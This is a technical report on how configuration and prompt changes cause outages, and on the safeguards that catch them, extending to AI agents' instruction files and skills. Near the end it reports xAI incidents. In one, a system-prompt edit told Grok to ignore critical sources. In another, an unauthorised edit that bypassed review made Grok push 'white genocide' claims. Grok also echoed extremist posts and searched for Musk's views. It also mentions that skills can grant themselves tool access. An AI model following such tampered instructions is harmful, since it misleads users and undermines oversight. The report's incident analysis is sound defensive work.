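| 4:43, 8 July | Staff delete the filter |
| 4:58 | The core routers can no longer process traffic |
| 6:00 | Rogers' technology chief alerts rival companies and warns them of possible cyberattacks |
| 8:54 | Rogers sends customers its first message |
| About 19:00 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 20:32 | Some customers regain service |
| 22:03 | Service has returned to some customers in every region |
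| 7:00, 9 July | End of the outage |

Finding the cause took about 14 hours, more than half of the total. At first, engineers could not read the error logs on the crashed routers. They had also made several changes in the same overnight maintenance window. The incident team suspected two of them and first worked on undoing the wrong one. The team concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the faulty configuration was on the distribution routers.

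Once engineers knew the cause, they restored one region after another. Millions of phones would try to register with the network as soon as it returned, so Rogers limited how quickly it accepted registrations. It removed the limit after every region looked healthy. Rogers gave mobile service priority over landlines so that as many people as possible could call 911.

Emergency calls had failed partly because Rogers' radio masts were still working, so phones did not automatically switch to another company's network, although some newer models did. Facebook's name servers had done roughly the opposite, removing themselves from the internet when they lost their connection to the data centres. Govindan and colleagues recommend that networks "fail open" in a large failure, so that equipment keeps carrying traffic even if the software controlling it has stopped. Rogers' experience suggests a limit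 to that advice, because equipment that stays up without the core network can do harm if it keeps users away from a working alternative.

### What a fast rollback needs

Engineers need a way into the system that does not depend on what they are fixing. Facebook and Rogers lost theirs, and so did Google in a 2019 outage. Medina recounts that a maintenance operation took down all the controllers for one region of Google's network. Engineers reached the controllers through that same network, so they could not restore them quickly, and the outage lasted about four hours.

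The dependency can return after a company has removed it. Meta reviewed its recovery tools after 2021 and now tracks which systems depend on which, to make sure that no dependency would block a recovery. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta missed. Meta's scheduler, the program that starts and stops other programs across a data centre, relied on a small data store that it had also come to manage. When engineers released a version of the scheduler with a bug that shut down running jobs, it shut down the data store too and then failed without it. The engineers could not undo the release in the usual way because that required the scheduler.

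Meta's engineers recovered with Belljar, a separate set of tools that can start programs without a scheduler. They launched a temporary copy of the scheduler with the faulty code turned off, let it restart everything else, and only then reversed the original release. Most users noticed only a short interruption because Meta was releasing the change in stages. It had reached only one data centre, and engineers diverted traffic away from it. The change was a binary release, so this problem is not limited to configuration changes. Meta's teams now have to practise with the tools regularly, because real emergencies are too rare to keep them familiar with them.

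Drills help only if they include the loss of ordinary access. Rogers had held drills before 2022, but they had not revealed that staff would be unable to phone each other or that the operations centre had a single connection. Rogers has since built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other companies. In its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), the CRTC accepted, based on the Xona Partners review, that Rogers had addressed the cause of the outage. But Xona Partners advised Rogers to go beyond "tabletop" exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure.

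Engineers also need to know which change to undo. Govindan and colleagues found that during most of Google's serious failures, somebody was carrying out a management operation nearby, so recent changes are the right place to start. But Google is likely to be upgrading some part of its network on any given day, and a long list of suspects slows the search. Suppose that engineers made *n* changes overnight, that each is equally likely to be at fault, and that undoing one and seeing whether the system recovers takes *t* minutes. The average search then takes

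(*n* + 1)/2 × *t*

Suppose engineers undo changes one at a time, and each trial takes 20 minutes. If every change is equally likely to be the cause, finding the bad one among 10 takes 110 minutes on average. With two changes, it takes 30. They could undo all the changes at once, but some may depend on others, or on work that people have done since.

Rogers' team had only two main suspects, so the number of changes cannot explain most of its 14 hours. The missing logs and the difficulty of reaching the routers probably mattered more, because they slowed every trial and left the team little evidence for choosing between the suspects. Loss of access therefore delays diagnosis as well as repair. Facebook's engineers also could not confirm what was wrong until they were inside the data centres.

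Undoing a change does not always reverse its effects. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed needed repair by hand even after the company withdrew it. A restart can also cause an overload, as it did at Google in June 2025. Engineers can avoid this by restoring the load in steps, but this prolongs the outage for users whose service is restored last.

After an earlier outage, in April 2021, Rogers began reconnecting phones gradually, which worked well in July 2022, and strengthened its mobile network in other ways. According to Xona Partners, it had not fully extended those improvements to its core network.

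## Safeguards for configuration changes and the evidence for them

A rollback can take hours, so companies also try to stop a bad change before it reaches every server. Besides its automatic rules, colleague review and live trial, Facebook in 2015 ran tests in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) for changes that affected the website, as *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* describes. Companies also prepare for changes that pass every check, by keeping an old copy of the configuration and by reversing changes automatically. A change meets these safeguards in roughly this order:

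| Safeguard | What goes in | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Version control and review | The differences between the old file and the new one | A colleague's judgement |
| Schema or validator | The new values | Rules that engineers wrote earlier |
| Test | The program, running with the new values | Whether it behaves as the test expects |
| Canary | A few live servers with the new values | How their health compares with the other servers' |
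| Staged rollout | Larger and larger groups of servers or users | Health measurements at each stage |
| Last known good | The new file and a saved older one | Whether the program can use the new file |
| Automatic rollback | The previous version and current health measurements | Limits that engineers set in advance |

### Version control and review

A version control system keeps every version of a file and records who changed it and when, so engineers can look up or restore an older one. This works only if saved versions never change. *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (Ranković, Šiljić and colleagues, 2024) describes what can go wrong if they do. Suppose a program reads version 1 of its settings, someone edits version 1 in place, and the program starts to misbehave. An engineer who then looks up version 1 finds values that the program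 never read. The paper's system, built for an open-source cloud platform, therefore requires a new version for every edit. It also lists the settings added, removed or altered between two versions, which shows engineers where to start looking when a program fails after a change.

Reviewers read a similar list of differences, called a diff. Sun and colleagues cite a figure that about half of Facebook's configuration changes were two-line revisions, so many diffs are quick to read. But a small change can do a lot of damage. Rogers' staff took down a national network by deleting one filter. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026), which tests language models on repairing faulty network settings, does not use the size of a diff to estimate harm, because a few changed lines can severely disrupt a network while a longer edit can be harmless.

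A reviewer may notice that a change does something its author did not intend or conflicts with another team's plans. She is unlikely to spot a latent defect, because it is in code that the diff does not show. The benefit of review is also hard to measure, because a change dropped after a colleague objects causes no incident to count.

### Schemas and validators

Loosely structured file formats accept a mistyped field name or text where the program expects a number. Facebook used a stricter format that rejects such mistakes, and Maurer recommends adding validators, short programs that check more detailed requirements. For example, a validator could check that a service's minimum number of servers is no higher than its maximum.

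In Cloudflare's outage of February 2026, a clean-up task sent a label without a value. The receiving program treated the label as text, which is allowed to be empty. If the schema had required the label to be either true or false, a check could have rejected the empty one before the task deleted anything. Tuber and Trumic say Cloudflare will standardise the format of such requests so that its systems can check whether they are properly formed.

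*Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites studies that found many settings lacked validators, even in mature software. A single setting may need rules about its type, range, meaning and relation to other settings, and engineers have to update those rules as the program changes.

### Language models as validators

Lian and colleagues tested whether a language model could find errors without anyone writing rules. Their tool, Ciri, works as follows:

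1. It puts the new file, or just the changes, into a prompt. It adds a few examples of valid and faulty configuration and some of the code that uses the settings.
2. It asks whether the configuration contains mistakes, which settings are wrong and why.
3. It rejects answers that contradict themselves, such as one that reports no errors but lists faulty settings.
4. It asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

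Using Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, Ciri found 45 of 51 real misconfigurations. Lian and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ciri scored about 0.8 on syntax and range errors, but only about 0.3 when the right value depended on another setting or on the software version. If both shares were 0.3, the tool would miss seven in ten errors, and seven in ten of its alarms would be false.

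Misleading documentation can cause false alarms. In an early trial without Ciri's additions, GPT-3.5 rejected a correct value of 0.01 because the setting's description implied a scale from 0 to 100, while the program used 0 to 1. It also accepted an option that did not exist, even though the file listed the valid ones.

These scores are for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models would probably do better. But a better model cannot find an error if the evidence is missing from its prompt. Lian and colleagues left out errors that depend on the machine and bugs that valid settings trigger, so Ciri's results do not show that it could have prevented an outage like CrowdStrike's.

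An agent can gather more evidence by inspecting the system itself. *RIVA* (2026) describes a group of agents that look for configuration drift, where a live system's settings no longer match the recorded ones. The agents check each setting with several tools in case one returns wrong data. They raised accuracy from 28% to 43.8% with working tools, and from 27.3% to 50% when some tools returned wrong data. They oddly did better with faulty tools, which suggests that the scores are noisy. The benchmark limits how the agents can investigate, so they might do better on a real system. Even so, agents that are wrong at least half the time should not approve changes on their own.

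### Tests with the real values

Sun and colleagues converted existing tests to use live settings. The converted tests detected all 51 real failures caused by wrong values and 11 of the 13 in which a valid value exposed a bug. In the other two, no existing test ran the faulty code. To save time, the system runs only the tests that use a changed setting, and it blocks the change if any of them fails.

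This detection rate depended on some manual work. Automatically converted tests found 51 of the 64 failures, or 79.7%. To catch 11 more, the researchers had to edit tests, usually by removing a line that reset the setting to a fixed value. PCheck, which tries out settings at startup, could have found at most 41 of the 64. Ciri's 45 of 51 probably refers to the same 51 wrong values, since the number matches and the two studies share authors. If so, Ciri's language model did slightly better than the automatically converted tests, which found 41 of them, but worse than the edited tests, which found them all.

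One of the new tests found an undocumented limit that an engineer couldn't have worked out from HBase's own documentation. Users could set HBase's web server to use five threads, but a library inside it needed at least six on the test machine.

The tests did worse on errors that the researchers planted, missing 300 of 1,055 (28.4%). In about three quarters of the misses, the tests either did not run the affected code or did not check for the effect, which was often slowness. In the rest, the program corrected or hid the bad value, so the tests had nothing to detect. The detection rate for real failures may overstate how well the tests catch errors in settings that few people change, although many of the planted errors would also be rare in practice.

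Sun and colleagues report no false alarms on 92 configuration files from publicly shared software packages, but they define false alarms narrowly. The tests rejected 85 values, 76 of which were correct in the package they came from. These 76 values failed because the researchers' server lacked a file or address, or because the tests came from a newer version of the program. An engineer would regard most of these as false alarms if the test machine's setup were at fault. These results support Sun and colleagues' recommendation to run the tests in the same environment as the live system.

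Testing a configuration file took 2 to 48 minutes on average, depending on the software, after the researchers excluded the slowest tests. Each file set about six values, so a typical two-line change would need fewer tests.

*Configuration testing for Borg at Google* (SPLASH 2023) explains that configuration languages are closer to data than to code, which usually makes ordinary unit tests impractical. Google therefore built a separate tool to test the settings for Borg, the system that runs its programs across its data centres. Hundreds of engineers use the tool and have responded well to it, but that is much weaker evidence that it works than a count of the failures it prevented.

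Tests also depend on someone anticipating the right situation. Before Cloudflare's February outage, engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove an address block, but not a task that deleted blocks without a customer's request. The data in their test environment did not reveal the problem, and reviewers missed it too.

### Canaries

A canary exposes a change to real traffic, so it can catch errors that no engineer thought to test for. At Facebook, a file called a canary spec defined the trial. The system might try the new value on 20 servers and then on a cluster of thousands. The change would fail if, for example, the click rate among users of those servers was lower than the rate among other users by more than a set percentage.

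Showing a change to 1% of users is not a safe substitute for a canary because, as Maurer points out, a change that crashes a server affects everyone whose requests go to it. Facebook therefore tried a new experiment on 1% of the users of a few servers before extending it to 1% of all users.

A canary can still miss a fault that only a rare request triggers. Suppose that a new setting crashes the program on a share *p* of requests. The chance that the canary receives at least one of them in *n* requests is:

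1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault affects 1 in 100,000 requests, the chance of it appearing at least once is 63% after 100,000 requests and 95% after 300,000. A canary that handles 1,000 requests a second reaches 300,000 in five minutes, but one that handles ten a second needs more than eight hours. A ten-minute trial is therefore much more likely to catch the fault on a busy service than on a quiet one.

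The formula assumes that dangerous requests arrive at a steady rate. During Google's release of new quota checks in 2025, no policy with blank fields arrived, so a larger canary would not have helped. For the same reason, a canary on a healthy system cannot test a setting that the program reads only in an emergency.

The health check also has to detect the fault. Suppose the bad request produces an ordinary error, and 1 in 10,000 requests fails anyway. In 300,000 requests, the canary would normally record about 30 errors, and the new setting would add three. The normal count typically varies by five or six by chance, so the extra errors would not stand out. The canary would need about nine million requests before the extra errors were three times the typical variation. A crash is easier to detect if crashes are otherwise rare.

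At Meta, the hard part was deciding which services should test each change. Service owners originally listed the settings that mattered to them, but the lists were often wrong because a service may use a library that reads settings the owner does not know about. The company then tracked which servers read which settings, so that its AutoCanary system could pick the right tests automatically. According to @Scale, AutoCanary now covers more than 80% of the services that could trigger a large incident.

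Wider coverage made false alarms more common, because the system blocks a change if any trial fails. If 20 independent trials each pass a safe change 99% of the time, the change passes all of them about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so the system would block almost one safe change in five.

The Meta engineer writing for @Scale gives an invented example with less reliable trials. A safe change has an 86% chance of passing three trials, but only a 23% chance of passing all six after the system adds three more. Dropping the worst trial raises the chance to 76%, so that trial alone passed safe changes only about 30% of the time.

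To find unreliable trials, Meta regularly tests each one on a change to a setting that no program reads. Such a change cannot do harm, so any failure is a false alarm, and AutoCanary skips trials that fail too often. This cut the average failure rate of individual trials by more than two thirds. The engineer knows of one large incident since then that a skipped trial might have caught. On that record, skipping trials looks worthwhile, though the number of smaller incidents it allowed is unknown.

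### Staged rollouts and health signals

Meta later made the canary much larger. *Limiting the Blast Radius* describes regional config validation, in which Meta applies a change to one randomly chosen data-centre region before sending it everywhere. Meta has more than 20 regions and can lose one without affecting users of its main products.

For about ten minutes, the system compares the region with its normal state using a few broad measurements, such as errors in Facebook or WhatsApp, crashes, revenue and sudden drops in likes or comments. Meta chose measurements that respond only to catastrophic failures, because a false alarm would delay the change and page an engineer at any hour. The check can therefore miss a change that makes a product slightly worse.

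If the region fails the check, the system blocks the change, and Meta can send the region's users elsewhere. Testing the change again might break a second region at the same time, so the system also prevents retries and calls an engineer to investigate.

In one case, an engineer set a timeout too low, which broke logins throughout the test region, and the system stopped the change there. Meta says the check has prevented at least half a dozen major outages in about two years. That count depends on Meta's judgment of what would have happened without the check, but the region-wide login failure is good evidence that the same setting would have caused trouble in other regions.

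A canary greatly reduces the harm from a bad change, even if users in the canary region are affected. Harm here is again the share of users exposed times the minutes until engineers undo the change. A bad setting that reaches everyone for ten minutes is equivalent to ten minutes of total outage, while the same setting on 1% of servers is equivalent to six seconds. The smaller exposure would still be better unless the fault took 100 times as long to find, or almost 17 hours. One of 20 equal regions would hold 5% of users, so ten minutes there would be equivalent to half a minute of total outage.

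Stages also help engineers identify a bad change that gets through. Suppose services in one region fail for ten minutes and recover, and then services everywhere fail. Engineers can search the test logs for changes that went to that region and then to the whole network at those times. According to Meta, there may be hundreds of candidates at first, but matching one stage typically leaves 10 to 20, and matching two leaves one to five.

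At the start of 2024, most of Meta's configuration changes did not go through this regional check. The company makes more than 100,000 such changes a day, many of them made by programs. The press reported on two Meta outages that year, and both followed changes that had not been validated enough. Over a few months, Meta raised the share of changes that went through the check from about 5% to more than 15%.

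The 15% is the share of changes that go through the regional check, while AutoCanary's 80% is the share of high-risk services that have their own trials, so Meta can protect most of its high-risk services even though most changes skip the regional check. The 2024 outages show that the remaining gap in protection matters.

### Last known good and automatic rollback

A *last known good* configuration is the most recent one that worked, kept as a fallback. Programs often crash when they receive an invalid new file. Facebook designed its system to keep using the old file and alert an operator because, according to Maurer, running on old settings is usually better than returning errors to users.

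Falling back to an old configuration file works well when the program detects that the new one is bad. It would have prevented most of the harm from Cloudflare's oversized feature file in November 2025. It does not help if the program accepts the new file and fails later, as CrowdStrike's sensor did. An old file can also be harmful, for example if it still allows access to someone whose permission the new one removes. In AWS's 2025 outage, an old plan overwrote a newer one, so a system that falls back to an old version needs a way to identify which version is current.

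Automatic rollback covers changes that the program accepts but that cause visible harm. Cloudflare already had it for software releases, with limits that each service's team set in advance. Some teams wait longer between stages than others, and some tolerate fewer errors even though this causes more false alarms.

Rollback was hard after Cloudflare's February outage because its customer records and the data its network ran on were in the same database, so engineers had to recover records from database snapshots. Tuber and Trumic describe plans to run the network on a separate snapshot that engineers could quickly revert, and to add a circuit breaker that would automatically stop changes if a process withdrew addresses too quickly or too widely. Rollback and circuit breakers both depend on detecting signs of harm.

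### Cloudflare's "Fail Small" programme

Cloudflare announced a programme called "Fail Small" in December 2025, after its two large outages that autumn and winter. It planned to release configuration in stages, make programs fail more safely, and ensure engineers could reach their tools in an emergency. It aimed to use staged configuration releases for all production systems by the end of March 2026.

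In spring 2026, Cloudflare declared the programme complete. Its teams could already stage configuration changes, but setting this up took each team a lot of work, so many teams didn't do it. A new component named Snapstone now packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors its effects and reverses it if necessary. In 2015, Maurer had similarly advised companies to use one common configuration system so that every team would get the same protection.

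Cloudflare also changed its programs to keep the old configuration, if possible, when a new file is unusable. If there is no old copy, each service either lets traffic through with reduced functions or blocks it, depending on which does less harm. The bot detection system, for example, would let visitors through without a reliable score.

Cloudflare also separated some services by type of customer. Workers, which runs customers' own programs, has a separate copy for free customers. Cloudflare updates that copy before paying customers' copies, so a bad release would first affect a small percentage of free customers. This limits how many customers a bad release harms, but free customers take more of the risk.

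During the 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from using tools they needed. The company then set up emergency backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026.

Cloudflare also collected its engineering rules in a document called the Codex. One rule bans the function that stopped the proxy in November, except in tests and build files. An AI reviewer checks the company's code against the rules, and a person does an extra review if it finds a possible violation. This is a cautious way to use a language model, because a false alarm takes up a colleague's time instead of blocking the change. Cloudflare thinks these rules would have stopped the faults behind both 2025 outages. That is plausible for the November outage, because the banned function is easy to recognise, but less so for the December one, because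 that bug was in old code that nobody was changing at the time.

It is too early to measure how well the programme works. Cloudflare says it has completed the work that would have prevented the two outages, but this is a judgement about past events. The company expects that a staged release would now catch the November file after it affected a small percentage of traffic. This is likely for websites that returned error pages. On the old proxy, websites kept running with wrong bot scores, so a staged release would catch the fault there only if a team monitored the scores.

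The February outage is also evidence about "Fail Small" because the faulty clean-up task was part of that programme. Engineers released the task before the planned checks on it were ready. Cloudflare would have been safer if it had finished the circuit breaker first.

### Speed against safety

Some changes, such as security rules and updates to bot detection, lose their value if they arrive late. Meta compares a delayed security setting to a front door that locks 20 minutes after its owner has left. Changes that redirect traffic or add servers are also urgent, because a delay can overload the system, so the time spent on a canary could help cause an outage.

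Delay also gives engineers a reason to avoid the checks. Meta's engineers noticed that too much friction might lead colleagues to use AutoCanary less. BestHub describes a case at Facebook in which an engineer ignored a canary's rejection, and the change crashed programs because of a subtle timing bug. False alarms make engineers more likely to ignore rejections. If checks wrongly stopped 1% of 100,000 daily changes, engineers would have 1,000 safe changes to investigate each day.

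One blocked change can hold up others. Cloudflare uses a tool called Salt to send settings to thousands of servers. By default, a failure stops the pipeline, which protects customers but delays other people's changes until someone fixes the problem.

The argument for waiting depends on how likely a change is to do harm. Let *q* be the chance that a change is bad and *H* the harm if it goes everywhere at once, in minutes of total outage. Let *D* be the length of the canary in minutes and *c* the harm from each minute of delay. If the canary catches the bad change and does little harm itself, waiting is better when:

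*q* × *H* > *D* × *c*

Cloudflare's December outage was equivalent to about seven minutes of total outage. Suppose that one change in 323 would cause an outage of that size, which is the rate for configuration pushes in the invented example above. A ten-minute canary is then worthwhile if each minute of delay does less than about 0.2% as much harm as a minute of total outage. Delaying a new button colour does far less harm than that. A canary may not be worthwhile for a rule that blocks a serious attack on many customers, especially if engineers have strong evidence that the rule is safe.

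The calculation supports a fast route for a small number of changes, which is close to Cloudflare's own view. Meta thinks most changes can wait up to about 30 minutes. More than 95% of the changes that go through its service checks and regional check finish within that time, so useful checks do not have to take days.

Urgency is also a poor reason to skip every check. A schema check adds almost no delay, and a team can try even an urgent rule on a few servers for a minute before sending it everywhere. CrowdStrike's July 2024 file was a defence against new attacks, but the change that set off Cloudflare's December outage turned off an internal test tool and could have waited.

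Companies can also make the safe route easier, so that engineers are less likely to bypass the checks. Meta built a tool that writes a basic canary spec for each new service, so the owner only has to accept it. Meta also skips unreliable trials, which serves the same purpose because engineers are more likely to trust a rejection if most rejections are correct.

Meta does not expect its regional check to ever cover every change. Some of its systems assume that every region has the same settings at all times, so engineers must redesign those systems before releasing changes in stages. Meta is working on faster checks for security and AI systems, where ten minutes can be too long to wait.

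## Agent instructions and skills that take effect without a release

Text files that an AI agent reads each time it starts determine much of its behaviour. A developer who edits one of these files changes what the agent does without retraining the model or releasing a new version of the program that runs it. The files are therefore configuration in the same sense as a firewall rule or a cache size. They differ from most configuration because a model has to interpret them, which makes it harder to check an edit and to notice a bad one.

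### What an agent reads when it starts

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It sends a Claude model the developer's request together with text from several other places:

| Part | Who writes it | When an edit takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anthropic | When Anthropic ships it, sometimes with a new version of Claude Code |
| Instruction files, named CLAUDE.md | A developer, her team or her organisation | At the start of the next session |
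| Skills | Developers, organisations, Anthropic or other suppliers | Usually within the running session |
| Tool permissions | A developer or her organisation, in settings, or the author of a skill | For a skill's permissions, when the agent next uses the skill |
| Stored notes | The agent itself | At the start of the next session |

Suppose a team wants its agents to check the formatting of code before saving it to the shared repository. A developer adds the line "Always run `make lint` before committing" to the project's CLAUDE.md. Once her colleagues download the change, their next sessions start with the new line and their agents will usually run the check, even though nobody has built or released anything.

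The model may receive instructions that no person has read in full. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code collects the CLAUDE.md files from the folder where the developer starts it and from every folder above, and joins them with the broadest first. Each file can import others, up to four levels deep. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md files from lower folders only when it opens something there. Two developers on one project can therefore run the same agent with different instructions.

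OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses instruction files named AGENTS.md, which Anthropic says Claude can also read. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex rebuilds its instruction chain on every run, so there is no stored copy to clear after an edit. A file named AGENTS.override.md replaces the regular one, and OpenAI suggests checking for a forgotten override when the wrong guidance appears.

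A program enforces tool permissions, so they behave like ordinary settings. If an organisation's settings forbid a command, Claude Code blocks it even if the model tries to run it. Instruction files only guide the model, and Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". For a rule that must always hold, Anthropic recommends settings or a hook, which is an action that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before each file edit.

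### How an agent chooses and loads a skill

A skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts or reference documents. SKILL.md begins with a few labelled fields, its metadata, which include a name and a description. Instructions in ordinary prose follow. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how an agent loads one for working with PDF files:

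1. At startup, the agent copies the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt.
2. A user asks for help with a PDF form. The model judges from the descriptions that the PDF skill is relevant and runs a command to read its SKILL.md.
3. SKILL.md refers to a separate file about filling in forms. The model reads that file too, because this task involves a form.
4. The skill includes a script that lists the fields in a PDF. The agent can run it and use the result without reading either the script or the PDF into the conversation.
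5. The agent fills in the form.

Loading in steps saves space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. But it also means that the agent decides whether to use a skill largely from its description. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, gives "Helps with PDFs" as a poor description. The better version names the tasks and includes words a user might type, such as "forms". Shortening a description to tidy it up could stop the agent from finding the skill, even though the skill's instructions are unchanged.

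A skill can also stop working because of a change elsewhere. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that Claude Code limits its list of skills to about 1% of the context window. If the list is too long, Claude Code drops some descriptions, starting with those of the least-used skills, and keeps only the names. The specification estimates about 100 tokens (short pieces of text) for each name and description, so a 200,000-token window has room for about 20 skills and a million-token window for about 100. Installing one more skill, or switching to a model with a smaller window, could therefore make the agent overlook a skill that nobody had changed. Claude Code records the overflow in a debugging log, which few people are likely to read without a reason.

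Edits to a skill spread quickly. Claude Code watches the skill folders on a developer's machine and applies changes during the session. It also downloads skills from her account on Anthropic's web service, including any her organisation provides, and checks for changes about every ten minutes while she works. If it cannot reach the service, it uses the copies on disk, as Facebook's servers did with their saved configuration.

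Reverting a bad edit to a skill does not fully undo it in sessions that have already loaded the skill. The text stays in the conversation, and Claude Code does not read the file again on later turns. Deleting the skill removes it from the list, but those sessions keep the old instructions. If the agent loads a corrected version later in the same session, Claude Code adds the new text below the old, so the model probably has both. A developer who has just fixed a skill should test the fix in a new session.

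A skill's metadata can list tools that the agent may use without asking. Claude Code applies this list for a project's skills even during an automated run in a folder that the developer has never marked as trusted. Anthropic warns that a skill "can grant itself broad tool access" and advises people to check these lists before running Claude Code in a shared repository. A skill's folder can also contain scripts, which are ordinary code, so a reviewer who reads only the instructions can miss the riskiest part of a change.

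### Where instructions behave like configuration

Instructions can also affect many agents at once. An organisation can install a CLAUDE.md file that every Claude Code session on its machines loads and that individual users cannot exclude. A badly worded line in that file affects all of its developers' agents at their next session. A project's own file reaches fewer people and is usually in version control, so colleagues can review a change and restore the earlier version. Those safeguards help only if the reviewer can predict what the model will do with the new line.

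The effect of an instruction also depends on the model that reads it, just as the effect of a setting depends on the program's version. CrowdStrike's July 2024 file was harmless to sensors older than version 7.11. An instruction that helps one model can likewise hurt the next. A team might write "explain every step in detail" for a model that tends to be terse. A newer model that already explains too much would then produce pages of commentary, although nobody had edited the file. The model upgrade would have triggered a latent defect in the old instruction.

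Anthropic offers a command that looks for instructions written for older models and proposes changes, so its engineers evidently expect outdated instructions to be a common problem. Anthropic also has to revise its own system prompt for new models. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, each model behaves slightly differently, and engineers spend time before each release adapting Claude Code to it.

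### Why a schema cannot check prose

The Agent Skills specification has precise rules for metadata. For example, a name can have up to 64 characters and can contain only lower-case letters, numbers and hyphens. The specification places "no format restrictions" on the instructions, and the standard's validator checks only the metadata and naming. Anthropic's example of a deployment skill has the agent run the tests, build the application and then send it to the live system. If someone swapped the first and last steps, so that the agent deployed the application before testing it, the file would still be valid.

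Claude Code also ignores unrecognised field names in a skill's metadata and reports no error. Anthropic recommends the field `disable-model-invocation` for deployment skills because it stops the model from starting them on its own. If a developer typed underscores instead of hyphens, Claude Code would ignore the line and the agent could deploy whenever the model judged it appropriate. Broken formatting has the same effect, because the skill then loads with no fields set. Anthropic's web service rejects a skill with an unknown field, so these silent failures come from a design choice rather than a limit of schemas.

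Prose is harder to check because an instruction can be clear on its own and still conflict with another, which no format check would detect. An organisation's file might forbid agents from changing the main copy of the code directly, while a team's file allows it for small fixes. Anthropic says that when two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

Another language model might catch errors in an agent's instructions. Claude Code has a command that makes Claude check a developer's instruction files and skills for outdated or conflicting text. The command probably shares the main weakness of Ciri, a tool that Lian and colleagues built to check ordinary settings. Ciri did poorly on errors that involved more than one setting. The check is worth running because it takes little effort, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the instructions are sound.

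### Why one good run proves little

Engineers can usually repeat a test of a new setting and get the same result, but a language model can respond differently to the same request with the same files, so a single successful run may be luck. Anthropic recommends collecting a few realistic requests and running each in a fresh session, once with the skill and once without it. The session needs to be fresh because the conversation in which someone wrote the skill may contain details that the instructions lack.

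A few requests are enough to expose a skill that fails badly, but not one that makes the agent slightly worse. Suppose the agent completes a share *p*₁ of its tasks with the old instructions and *p*₂ with the new ones, and each version gets *n* independent runs. The measured difference then varies by chance, with a standard error of:

√((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*)

If a bad edit lowers the success rate from 60% to 57%, 200 runs of each version give a standard error of about five percentage points, which is larger than the three-point drop. About 2,150 runs of each version would make the drop twice the standard error. Even then, a team that acted only on measured differences of at least three points would miss the drop about half the time. At five minutes a run, those 4,300 runs would take roughly 360 hours of agent time. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the noise,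 because some tasks are hard for either, so a well-designed test could need considerably fewer runs.

A bad server setting is often much easier to catch than an instruction that makes an agent's work slightly worse. If the setting crashes a program at startup, one run is enough to find it. A rare crash takes a larger sample, but a team can still find it by counting crashes. To find a small decline in an agent's work, the team needs a way to score that work.

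### xAI's prompt changes in 2025

Companies that run AI products have explained several incidents in which changes to instructions caused harm. These are individual cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's AI services but did not have a separate category for prompt edits.

Three of the incidents involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. In February 2025, X users noticed a new line in Grok's publicly readable system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer, Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had joined from OpenAI and said that xAI reverted the change once people pointed it out.

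Publishing the prompt helped in this case because the fault was visible in the text. Fewer people might have noticed it from the answers alone, since it is hard to tell when a chatbot has left out a source.

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement that Gizmodo quotes. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain it.

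xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company promised additional checks on its employees. xAI also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as The Decoder (2025) notes. A short test on ordinary questions would almost certainly have exposed the edit, since so many answers went off topic. But a person who could bypass review could perhaps have bypassed the test too, so the more important fix is to prevent anyone from changing the live prompt except through the checks.

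In July 2025, Grok's instructions apparently changed without anyone editing the prompt directly. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that Grok depended on restored retired instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Grok's replies then echoed extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

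xAI said that the cause had nothing to do with the underlying language model, according to Wccftech. In a count of outages by trigger, this incident would fall under code, although the harm came through the instructions. The retired text was a latent defect, and deleting it when it went out of use would have prevented the failure. Musk gave a different explanation at the time, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Both could be true, because instructions about how to read posts could have made the model follow them too closely.

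xAI also used the prompt to make a repair. Later that month, users found that a new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI responded by changing the system prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes.

All of these explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a single employee or stray code instead of its own supervision. The basic facts are still credible, because outsiders saw the February line themselves and the problem in May started and stopped suddenly, as one would expect from a change to the prompt.

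### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

Grok's faults in May and July were obvious to the public within hours. Anthropic had the opposite problem in March and April 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become worse and its engineers could not at first reproduce what they described. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Type | In effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
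| Lower default for how long the model thinks | Setting | 4 March to 7 April | 34 |
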